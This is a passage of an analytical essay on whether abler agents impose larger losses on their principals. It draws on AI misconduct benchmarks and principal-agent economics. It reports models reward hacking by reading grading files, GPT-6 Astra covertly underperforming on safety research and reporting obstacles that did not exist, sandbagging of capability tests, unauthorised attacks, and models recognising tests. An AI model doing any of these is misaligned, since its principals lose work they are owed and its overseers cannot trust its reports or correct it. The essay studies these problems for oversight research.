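| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 20.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 35.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are safer than smaller ones in the same family. The three GPT-5.4 models fit that conclusion, but Google's Gemini models don't, because the abler Pro misbehaved more often than Flash. GPT-5.5 looks better than GPT-5.4 in this study, but worse than GPT-5.1 in the study by Li, Fung and colleagues.

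Misconduct varies much more between developers than within model families. In the first column, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved about 300 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the rule-breaking study, Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 62.8% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke them in none of its 80. These models are all advanced, so capability is unlikely to explain the gaps. A plot of misconduct against capability for models from different developers will therefore largely reflect which developers had the most capable models.

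### How developers trained the models

Thaman's results suggest that training matters a great deal. The table covers six of the 13 models, two from each of three developers.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |

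The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its models V3 and R1-Zero the same design and initial training. It then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero completed slightly more tasks and hacked 23 times as often. The small difference in success is unlikely to explain such a large difference in hacking, so the later training is the more likely cause. Thaman calls this strong evidence but does not attribute the difference to reinforcement learning alone, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

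OpenAI's models show the same pattern. Those whose training relied most on reinforcement learning hacked more than GPT-4o, and o3 hacked the most. But these models were also more capable than GPT-4o, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether training or capability is responsible. The two Anthropic models suggest that it is training, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed more tasks than either o3 or the older Claude model and didn't hack at all.

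Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and hacking works out at about +0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. Without the two Claude 4.5 models it rises to about +0.61. A researcher who had tested only the other 11 might have concluded that abler models cheat more. (Success is also an imperfect measure of ability here. When o3 copied the answers from the grading file, the test recorded a correct answer as well as a hack.)

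If reinforcement learning makes models both more capable and more likely to cheat, training is a confounder, and capability by itself might do no harm. Customers would still face more cheating from more capable models if developers mostly produce them this way. But the safety training in the study by Eshuijs and colleagues made models behave better, so the effect of training depends on what developers train for.

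### The same models on different tests

How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave four models two existing benchmarks for reward hacking. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of these tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%.

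Neither test can show much of a trend among such models, because an abler model has almost no room to improve on 2% and can't do worse than 100%.

Roth and colleagues also built a test from 89 practical computing tasks. They left the solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could find, and logged every time an agent opened one of those files. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on this test but least often on ImpossibleBench, so which model cheats most depends on the test.

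The wording of the task mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks without a warning, in 15.9% after a vague warning against unintended shortcuts, and in none when it was told to leave solutions and tests alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks without a warning and in 59.8% with the vague warning. It still hacked in 16.3% of tasks after an explicit instruction not to read the folder.

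Not every recorded hack would have harmed the user. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The log records this the same way as an undisclosed hack.

In two of the scenarios that Li, Fung and colleagues tested, an agent checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and reported the result. The models manipulated the data or otherwise broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. The researchers suggest that the models may associate the two settings with different risks and degrees of accountability.

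Taking away the reason and the means to misbehave had an even larger effect. In AM-Bench, each of the ten models misbehaved in at most 1.3% of runs when there was neither a threat nor an opportunity. Thaman made hacking harder by protecting the grading files and checking each step, and the average hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant drop in the number of tasks completed. As in Armstrong's argument about institutions, the same agents behaved very differently depending on what they could gain and get away with.

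### Two generations of OpenAI's models

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some research without disclosing it. OpenAI staff had noticed in August that the model was abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly with a different model.

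IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI experiment on programming tasks. Researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that the same task looked like research on either AI safety or AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

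This experiment comes closer than most to measuring agency loss, because Astra's work on the capabilities version shows roughly what an equally able agent would have done if it were willing. By that standard, the safety researchers got nearly 40% less work than they could have.

The cause is still unclear. The gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap nearly vanished when OpenAI excluded every run in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes a simpler explanation, that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly.

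Two models can't show whether sabotage rises steadily with ability or these two just differ, even though Astra is the abler one and only Astra had the gap. If generations varied purely at random, the newer of any two would be worse half the time. Three generations would get steadily worse by chance one time in 6, and five would one time in 120.

The choice of test was also likely to make Astra look worse than Sol. OpenAI designed the test after its staff had seen the fault in Astra, and Sol may have had faults that nobody built a test for.

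Another comparison of the same two models had the opposite result. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack unauthorised targets when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. If OpenAI had published only this test, the newer model would have looked like a great improvement. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

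The evidence on a later generation, GPT-6.2 Astra, is inconclusive. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If abler models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, their scores will improve even if their conduct in ordinary use doesn't, just as a clever employee can have a clean record because their misconduct was never recorded.

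### How much does the misconduct cost?

Like the studies of employees, most of these experiments measure how likely agents are to misbehave, not how much their principals lose. Copying a correct answer may do no harm and falsifying a blood test could kill a patient, but each can count as one case.

Li, Fung and colleagues also had other AI models rate each run for severity from 0 to 5. Severity and violation rate can rank models differently. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke the rules less often than GPT-5.5 (16.2% of runs against 21.2%), but its average severity was more than twice as high (1.68 against 0.71). This is partly because the severity scale gives points for negligence, which the violation count leaves out. Even a severity score can't be converted into money or harm, because nobody was relying on the work.

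The rates don't carry over directly to real workplaces either. Researchers create the temptation on purpose, and a model in use may encounter a comparable one rarely or every day. Li, Fung and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen in deployment or to show the effect of a particular kind of training.

The experiments also don't isolate capability. When a company replaces a model with an abler one, the new model is usually also more recent and trained differently, and it often comes from a different developer. Giving both models the same task and permissions doesn't remove these differences. A company choosing between two models can test both and ignore why their results differ, but a claim about scaling has to separate the effect of capability from the effects of these other differences.

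Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how people evaluate language models and their safety. They decline to infer a general effect of scale from the reward hacking rates reported for different models, because those rates don't separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its training, design, instructions and tasks. They regard the comparison of DeepSeek's two models as suggestive evidence about that family only.

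## Does evidence about human agents extend to agents far abler than their principals?

Most agents studied so far had someone around who was able enough to catch them. Finance directors face auditors of roughly their own ability, and a regent who wanted to rob a child king had to worry about other shrewd nobles. In the AI experiments, researchers mostly planted the temptations themselves and could read the logs afterwards. The 2019 dispute was partly about agents that nobody can check in these ways.

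Judging agents far abler than their principals by the agents people have observed is extrapolation, or extending a relation beyond the range of the data. It can go wrong in either direction. A rope may hardly stretch under any load up to 100 kilograms, yet snap at 150. Children grow about 6 centimetres a year between the ages of 2 and 12, but extending that line to age 40 would predict adults over three metres tall. Testing more ropes with light loads, or measuring more children, wouldn't correct either mistake. A margin of error reflects the noise in the data and is calculated on the assumption that the line has the right shape.

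Ability and misconduct are almost uncorrelated among employees, but misconduct could still rise steeply at higher levels of ability. A steep rise among people could also level off beyond the human range. For example, if more skilled accountants hide a larger share of their thefts, that trend has to stop once they hide all of them.

### When an agent can beat the checks

Suppose a company's treasurer would have to get past ten independent checks to steal its reserves. He cares only about himself, and he would gain four times as much by succeeding as he would lose by being caught. If his chance of success is *p*, he will try only if 4*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above 20%. If he beats each check with probability *q*, then *p* = *q*^10.

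| Chance of beating each check | Chance of beating all ten | Does he try? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | No |
| 70% | 3% | No |
| 84% | 17% | No |
| 86% | 22% | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | Yes |

A researcher who studied a million treasurers from the first three rows would find no thefts, and so no link between theft and ability. That would be correct for those treasurers but badly wrong for the next row. A perfectly loyal treasurer would also have "No" in the first three rows, and in every row after them, so records from the first three can't show whether a treasurer is perfectly loyal.

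Thefts might even become rarer as treasurers become abler, until the treasurers are good enough to get away with stealing. If less able treasurers overestimate their chances, some of them will steal and get caught, while abler ones will see that it isn't worth the risk.

The threshold depends on the checks as well as on the agent. With twenty checks instead of ten, the treasurer would try something only if he could beat each one more than 92% of the time. If principals improve their checks as fast as their agents improve, the agents may never cross the threshold.

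None of this shows that any real agent has such a threshold. Real treasurers also differ in greed and nerve, so theft would probably rise gradually instead of suddenly, and a few early thefts would give some warning.

### Safe because it can't do much

Some of the reassurance about current AI models depends on which side of such a threshold they are. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate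 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

If they are right, the absence of catastrophes is weak evidence about abler models. A loyal model and a treacherous one would both have caused none if neither could do great damage, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The record of smaller misdeeds is more informative because current models can commit them and sometimes do.

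An argument from limited capability also has to be made again for each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned an earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic argued would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Part of the reassurance there also came from what Opus 4 couldn't do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automating research and development.

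### What principal–agent theory covers

A good theory might predict what happens even where there are no data, just as engineers can calculate the load that will break a bridge without breaking it. Hanson pointed to the economic literature on agency for such predictions, and in 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined how much guidance it could provide.

They found that economists had hardly studied the relevant case. After extensive searching and conversations with several contract theorists, they had only two papers in which the principal was more "boundedly rational" than the agent, meaning more limited in her ability to reason. Economists usually have reason to study the opposite case, such as a sophisticated firm that profits from its customers' mistakes. (One admirer of their work pointed out that they hadn't described how they searched, so nobody could repeat the search or see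 what it might have missed.)

The models' conclusions are also sensitive to their assumptions. A small change in how effort affects results can completely change the best contract, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubted that there was any general answer to how large AI agents' rents would be.

Their most important objection was that the models usually assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Many fears about AI concern actions that nobody foresaw. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A principal who knew about that option would forbid it. A model with such a principal will predict modest losses only because it excludes unforeseen actions.

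A rational principal can also decline to delegate, like the investors in Biais and Landier's model, so she never expects to end up worse off than she would be without an agent. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that, all else equal, delegating to a better-informed agent can leave the principal worse off, but that better information for the agent never hurts her if she chooses optimally between delegating and acting herself. To choose well, though, she has to know what sort of agent she is dealing with. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* notes that classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, and calls this unrealistic for AI systems.

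### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered that thousands of critiques take this form. Every theory makes assumptions that someone can call unproven, so the complaint would count equally against any theory in any field. He added that real principals are often unaware of things, so researchers would have had plenty of reason to model unawareness if models without it failed to explain a large part of real agency problems. He also denied calling the literature strong evidence against high rents. He had said that those who thought AI was radically different from the cases in that literature bore the burden of argument.

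This is a good answer to the general complaint that economists simplify, but a weaker one to the objection about unforeseen actions, which identifies a specific assumption and explains how it rules out the outcome in dispute. A theory can work very well for sales bonuses and still not cover an option that the principal has never imagined.

Carlier and Davidson themselves doubted that models of unawareness would help much. In one model they found, an employer doesn't know that a worker can boost short-term results in ways that hurt the firm later. The worker gains and the employer loses, as anyone could have guessed from the set-up. Hanson replied that models can be useful even when their conclusions follow quite directly from their assumptions, as with supply and demand.

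Hanson had claimed more specifically in 2019 that some models did combine boundedly rational principals with perfectly rational agents, and that these models "don't display huge added agency rents". A reader asked which models he meant, and Hanson sent a link to a general search for papers on principals and agents. The reader, who had already looked through the five review articles in Hanson's post and searched elsewhere, asked again. Hanson then sent a narrower search and three papers. According to the reader, in all three either only the agent was boundedly rational or both sides were equally so. Hanson may still have had such models in mind, but this exchange leaves his claim without support.

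Christiano thought the gap in the literature mattered less, because being less intelligent is much like having less information. A baker who can't work out what her accounts imply is like one who has never seen them. On this view, existing models of hidden information already cover clever agents, and a principal's limited reasoning should leave her about as badly off as missing facts do. Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents should have much more of it.

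Christiano's comparison works well when the principal knows which facts she is missing. If she doesn't know whether flour costs £20 or £25 a sack, she can allow for both. The comparison works less well for Russell's ocean example, because the principal can't allow for a possibility she hasn't thought of.

### Models with a weaker principal

Since then economists have published more models in which the principal is at a disadvantage, though usually in just one respect.

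In some cases, the principal doesn't know all the options. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, studied an agent who always prefers a higher action than the principal does and can choose which options to tell her about. Suppose the baker's manager likes expensive ovens. If the baker knew about every oven, she would let him spend up to £10,000. He tells her only about ovens under £8,000 and one at £11,000. She values his judgement of how busy the shop will be and doesn't want him stuck with an oven that is too small, so she allows the £11,000 one. By hiding the ovens priced in between, he gets her to permit one she would otherwise have forbidden.

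There is some evidence that this happens. In a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors, Auster and Pavoni found that advisers offered less knowledgeable clients fewer products, which the clients perceived as more extreme. The harm in their model is limited, though, because the principal permits only actions she can name. If she listed forbidden actions instead, the agent could do anything she hadn't thought of. An AI agent with open-ended access to a computer is closer to the second arrangement.

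A principal may also not realise how able an agent can be. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who has never heard of contractors with very low costs. No contractor has any reason to tell her about them, so she never finds out. If the lowest cost she can imagine is 3 per unit, a contractor whose cost is 1 can take the contract she designed for a cost of 3 and keep an extra 2 per unit as rent. But she is no worse off than she would have been with the best contractor she had imagined, so in this model the agent's rent rises without making the principal poorer.

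The most direct treatment of AI is *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026). In one of its examples, an AI agent chooses an action, such as how much money to spend. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI knows the right amount but wants to exceed it by a bias *b*, and it can't take any action above its capability *c*. The human tests the AI and then caps its actions. An able AI can fail the tests on purpose (sandbagging), but a weak one can't fake a high score.

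If the human knew the bias, the best cap for an AI able to reach it would be 1 − *b*, so more biased AIs should get tighter caps. When abler AIs are less biased, they get looser caps and have no reason to hide their ability. The human then does as well as if she knew everything about them. When abler AIs are more biased, they would fail the tests on purpose to get a looser cap. Testing is then useless, and her best option is to set the same cap for all of them.

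The table shows how this affects agency loss in one of their illustrations, where bias rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as capability rises from 0.5 to 1, and in the reverse case. Each figure is the average squared error, in thousandths, above that of a loyal AI of the same capability. The figures follow from their formulas if all levels of capability are equally likely.

| | Capability 0.5 | Capability 1 |
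|---|---|---|
| Bias rises with capability | 4 | 55 |
| Bias falls with capability | 27 | 9 |

The loss grows more than twelvefold in the top row and falls by about two-thirds in the bottom row. Bergemann and colleagues assume a relation between capability and bias and work out what follows, so finding out which row describes real AI systems requires evidence from outside the model.

Their work shows that a capability gap needn't cause large losses. In another example, a weak monitor that doesn't know the right action sets the rewards for a strong AI, and the human can design the choice of rewards so that the AI does exactly what she wants. This requires that the monitor can see the AI's bias and that the rewards depend on the exact action the AI takes. The general framework also starts from a known set of possible actions, an assumption Carlier and Davidson objected to.

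Other recent models relax different assumptions. The principal in *Delegation without Priors* (2026) can't say how often different circumstances will arise, so she picks the rule that minimises her largest possible regret. She still knows that the agent wants a higher action than she does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers an AI far abler than the institutions that oversee it, but assumes that it tries to carry out its mandate.

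*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves unusually fast. If nobody can perfectly distinguish them from ordinary machines, they take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is close to the concrete model Hanson asked for, but its mutants need not be cleverer than anyone, because they win by multiplying fast and being hard to detect.

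### Can old models describe new agents?

Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether models of people will work for AI. Hadfield and Koh argue against simply relabelling the human agents in existing models as AIs, because researchers know too little about whether AI systems have stable preferences and beliefs, and what holds for one generation of systems may not hold for the next. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues instead that principal-agent tools apply wherever agents have hidden information and conflicting goals.

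Its example shows what else those tools need. A mine owner can't see whether her worker is working. He finds gold worth $2,000 two times out of three if he works, and one time in three if he idles. When he finds no gold, he produces $500. A $100 bonus for finding gold gets him to work and raises her expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

Now suppose the worker learns to pass off worthless rock as gold. He can idle, collect the bonus every time and leave her with $900 on average, less than she had before she offered the bonus. Her loss relative to having a loyal worker who needed no bonus rises from about $67 to $600. The contract was sound as long as she could recognise gold. Whether standard theory applies to a very able AI agent depends largely on whether its principal can still tell good results from fake ones.

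### Who has to prove what?

Hanson's rule that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI is radically different has some merit, because people can invent any number of thresholds and most of them won't exist. Carlier and Davidson granted that a break with past experience counts against a scenario, though they thought such a break followed fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence. But the claim that the relation stays flat also extrapolates to agents nobody has observed.

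If the default is "no effect", principals go on trusting abler agents until they have evidence that they should stop, so they don't reject good agents because of a frightening story. This works well when the first failure is small enough to learn from. In the treasurer example, though, no amount of evidence from below the threshold could overturn the default, and the first evidence against it would be the loss of the reserves.

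If the default is "unknown", the lack of evidence in the literature is no reason for either reassurance or alarm. A principal who refuses every abler agent until someone proves it safe is treating "unknown" as "dangerous".

A principal who admits she doesn't know still has to choose. Suppose an ordinary adviser leaves the monarch with 90 a year and a much abler one would leave 180, unless the abler one can defeat every check, in which case the monarch loses 1,000. If the chance of that is *x*, the abler adviser is better on average when 180(1 − *x*) − 1,000*x* is more than 90, which means *x* is below about 7.6%. Assuming "no effect" amounts to setting *x* at 0, and demanding proof of safety amounts to setting it at 1. Someone who starts from "unknown" has to argue whether *x* is above or below 7.6%, and a thousand loyal advisers of ordinary ability may be very little evidence either way.

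Evidence from ordinary agents is a better guide to slightly abler agents than to vastly abler ones. If a threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next hundred small steps in capability, the next step has a 1% chance of crossing it. Fifty such steps have a 50% chance of crossing it, even though each step looks about as safe as the one before.

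## What evidence could settle the question?

Few of the studies described so far were designed to test whether abler agents cost their principals more. Nobody could run the ideal study in full, but parts of it are feasible, and corruption researchers have already done some of the hardest ones.

### Designing the study

Suppose a bakery chain is about to hire managers for several thousand shops and lets researchers decide who goes where.

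The researchers first decide what to measure. To calculate agency loss, they need a benchmark of how a loyal manager at each level of ability would perform, which they could get by having trusted managers of each level run a few shops. They also decide whether the claim is about the mean, the tail or the worst case, and how long to track the managers. One year would be too short to catch a manager who spends two years winning the chain's trust.

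Studies that could settle the question enrol every shop before anyone knows how its manager will turn out, and they keep following shops that close and managers who leave. This prevents scandals and bankruptcies from affecting which cases enter the data.

Next they vary ability and authority independently. They select applicants the chain is willing to hire, some with high scores on an ability test and some with lower scores, and assign them to shops by lottery. They use a separate lottery to decide whether each manager only runs the shop (narrow authority) or also chooses suppliers and pays the bills (broad authority).

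Managers with high scores may also differ in age, wealth or connections. The study therefore measures the effect of hiring a high scorer, which is the effect that matters for the chain, and not the effect of ability alone. To isolate ability, researchers would have to change it, for example by giving some managers extra training at random. With AI agents, they can change how much a model reasons before it acts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with four models, in which the agents exceeded their instructions in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But reasoning time is only one part of capability.

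The inspectors also need a method that abler managers can't evade more easily than less able ones. Weighing the flour is better than reading invoices, which a clever manager can forge. To check the method, the researchers could ask some managers from each group to hide a known sum and see how much of it the inspectors find.

An agent can also look honest because it is incompetent. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied AI agents that could sabotage one another. The model GLM-5 had no violations in two of the conditions, but this was partly because it returned blank text in 28% to 35% of its calls there.

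Finally, the researchers publish in advance which results would count against each side. Suppose everyone agrees that a 10% rise in average loss would matter. If the 95% interval for the effect of ability runs from −5% to +6%, the study counts against the claim that abler agents cause noticeably larger losses on average. An interval from +15% to +50% counts against Hanson's impression that they don't. An interval from −30% to +60% counts against neither, although a careless reader might report it as "no effect". None of these results would refute a concern about rare, very large losses, because they only measure the average.

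This design tests what happens when one employer picks an abler agent. To learn what happens when the whole pool becomes abler, researchers would have to choose towns by lottery and give every business in them abler managers. To test Christiano's point about rival kingdoms, they would have to hold lotteries among competing groups and measure each group's influence as well as its losses.

### Reading the results

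Here are some invented results, as average monthly losses per shop.

| | Narrow authority | Broad authority | Effect of broad authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker manager | £100 | £400 | +£300 |
| Stronger manager | £80 | £900 | +£820 |
| Effect of greater ability | −£20 | +£500 | |

The bottom row gives the effect of ability with authority held fixed. Stronger managers cost £20 less when their authority is narrow and £500 more when it is broad. The right-hand column gives the effect of authority, which is much larger for stronger managers.

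The interaction is the difference between the two effects of ability, or 500 − (−20) = £520. The difference between the two effects of authority is the same, 820 − 300 = £520. The interaction measures how much more harm broad authority does when the agent is abler. If it were zero, ability would have the same effect in every post.

Averaging the two effects of ability gives +£240, which is correct only for a chain in which half the posts carry broad authority. If only 2% did, the average effect would be 0.98 × (−20) + 0.02 × 500, or about −£10. Abler managers cost more on average if more than about 4% of posts carry broad authority. Two researchers who studied different chains could therefore report opposite effects of ability without either being wrong.

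The interaction may be the most useful of these numbers because it shows what the chain can do about its losses. With results like these, the chain could hire the most able people it can find and restrict what they control. If ability had raised losses by £500 in both columns, restricting authority wouldn't remove the extra cost. Restricting authority would also be a mistake if an abler manager could use that authority to earn the chain an extra £3,000 a month.

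Ordinary company records usually have good data for only two of the four cells, because companies give broad authority to their abler managers and narrow authority to the rest. Comparing those two groups would show £900 against £100, but not that ability accounts for −£20 of the £800 difference and authority for +£820.

Researchers should also say beforehand how they will measure an interaction. If losses rise from £10 to £20 in one column and from £30 to £60 in the other, the increase is three times as large in the second column but the loss doubles in both, so there is an interaction in pounds but not in ratios. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses ratios of odds, on which a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. A principal who pays for the losses may care more about pounds. In the bakery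 table, the effect of ability reverses by either measure.

### How many cases it takes

Researchers usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power. If there is no real difference, the study will report one only 5% of the time, and if there is a difference of the size they expect, they will detect it 80% of the time. To compare two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

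*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the chosen significance and power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The researchers need 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or about 680 cases per group, to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 15%. They need about 235,000 per group to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000.

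In the larger study, about 24 disasters would occur in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a doubling in rare events takes about that many disasters, whatever the rate. Proving by direct counting that abler agents cause twice as many disasters would therefore mean waiting for about 70 of them, which no employer would agree to and no ethics committee should approve.

Detecting an interaction between ability and authority takes more cases than comparing two groups. Suppose stronger agents with broad authority fail 15% of the time and the other three groups fail 10% of the time. Comparing stronger and weaker agents with broad authority takes 680 cases in each group. Showing that ability has a different effect under broad authority than under narrow authority takes about 1,250 cases in each of the four groups, or 5,000 in all, because random variation in all four groups affects the estimate.

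These numbers assume independent cases. Suppose a study uses 20 monthly records from each manager, and any two records from the same manager have a correlation of 0.2. The required number of records then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Each group would need about 3,300 records instead of 680, drawn from about 164 managers.

The same problem is more serious for AI, because running one model a million times still gives researchers a sample of only one model. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between capability and misconduct takes about 29 models, and more if several come from one developer and share its training methods. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples, but from only 23 models made by four developers. They were more confident in their findings about what influences each model than in any trend with capability.

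Some conditions in *Permitted but Unauthorized* had only ten runs, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%.

### Reaching the tail without counting disasters

Since direct counting is so expensive, researchers use other methods to study rare losses. Each replaces some of the missing cases with an assumption.

Quantile regression estimates how a high quantile of losses, such as the 95% quantile, changes with ability. Ordinary regression fits a line to the average loss. Quantile regression at 95% gives errors 19 times as much weight when the line is too low as when it is too high, so about 95% of the losses end up below the line. This would show whether abler agents have smaller typical losses but worse bad months. It needs a sample with enough bad months. With 1,000 cases, the 99% quantile depends on about ten losses, and the regression can't describe disasters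 rarer than those in the data.

Extreme-value models extrapolate from the largest observed losses. If 1% of losses exceed £100 and 0.25% exceed £200, doubling the threshold cuts the share of losses above it to a quarter. If that pattern continues, 0.01% will exceed £1,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI. Some questions are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from a model. The researchers estimated that chance for each question in a small set, rescaled the ten highest values, fitted a line to them and extended it to a far larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

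The method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the tested ones and that the tail keeps its shape. For agents, the second assumption means that whatever produces the small losses also produces the huge ones. That may be true of careless trading, but it is doubtful for a treasurer who waits to steal until he can take everything.

With an AI model, researchers can also make the rare event common and then correct for the change, a method called *importance sampling*. They can't do this with a human agent such as a finance director. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. The researchers could then estimate probabilities of around 1 in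 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate leaves out any harmful answer that the original model could produce but the altered one can't.

Near misses can be counted among human agents too. Suppose 1% of weaker agents get past every check but the last, and the last check fails 1% of the time, so their disaster rate is 1 in 10,000. Telling a 1% near-miss rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 cases per group. Telling the corresponding disaster rates apart, 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, takes about 235,000.

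Comparing agents by their near misses assumes that near misses turn into disasters equally often for both kinds of agent. That could easily be false, because abler agents may be better at getting past the last check. If stronger agents have half as many near misses (0.5% instead of 1%) but get past the last check in 4% of them, their disaster rate is 0.5% × 4%, or 2 in 10,000. That would be twice the weaker agents' rate, even though the near-miss count would make the stronger agents look twice as safe.

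A stress test creates the dangerous opportunity on purpose. If a chance to take the reserves comes up in 1 job out of 1,000, and an agent takes it 10% of the time, the disaster rate is again 1 in 10,000. Researchers can estimate the 10% from tests and compare it with a 20% rate using only about 200 cases per group. The tests don't show how often the chance comes up, so researchers need another source for that, and agents have to behave in the test as they would in real life. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the output of some of the newest models they tested often mentioned being in a test.

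Stress tests can also lower a threshold enough for today's agents to reach it. The treasurer in the earlier example would steal only if he could beat each of ten checks more than about 85% of the time. With five checks, the figure falls to about 72%. Researchers can remove checks in a setting where the money isn't really at risk to find out whether today's agents have such a threshold. They can also create a wide capability gap without waiting for abler agents, by giving a strong AI agent a much weaker AI model as its principal. However, the weaker model may not make the mistakes that a person would.

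The way researchers build a stress test can spoil the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues call the problem "circular analysis". Their tests produced almost no misconduct at first, so they had to revise them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a test, 20 times each, on an agent whose true failure rate is 5% on every version. The chance that at least one version will show three or more failures (15% or higher) is about 79%. If the researcher keeps that version, removes the threat to the agent and runs it again, the failure rate will probably fall back towards 5%, even if the threat made no difference.

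Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by judging each revision on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models. Researchers who compare weak and strong agents should do the same, because a test tuned until the strong agent failed will make strong agents look bad.

### Roads in Java and factories in Gujarat

Random assignment is the best method available for studying people, and two field experiments show how much it can achieve. Neither varied ability, but both dealt with problems that any study of ability will face.

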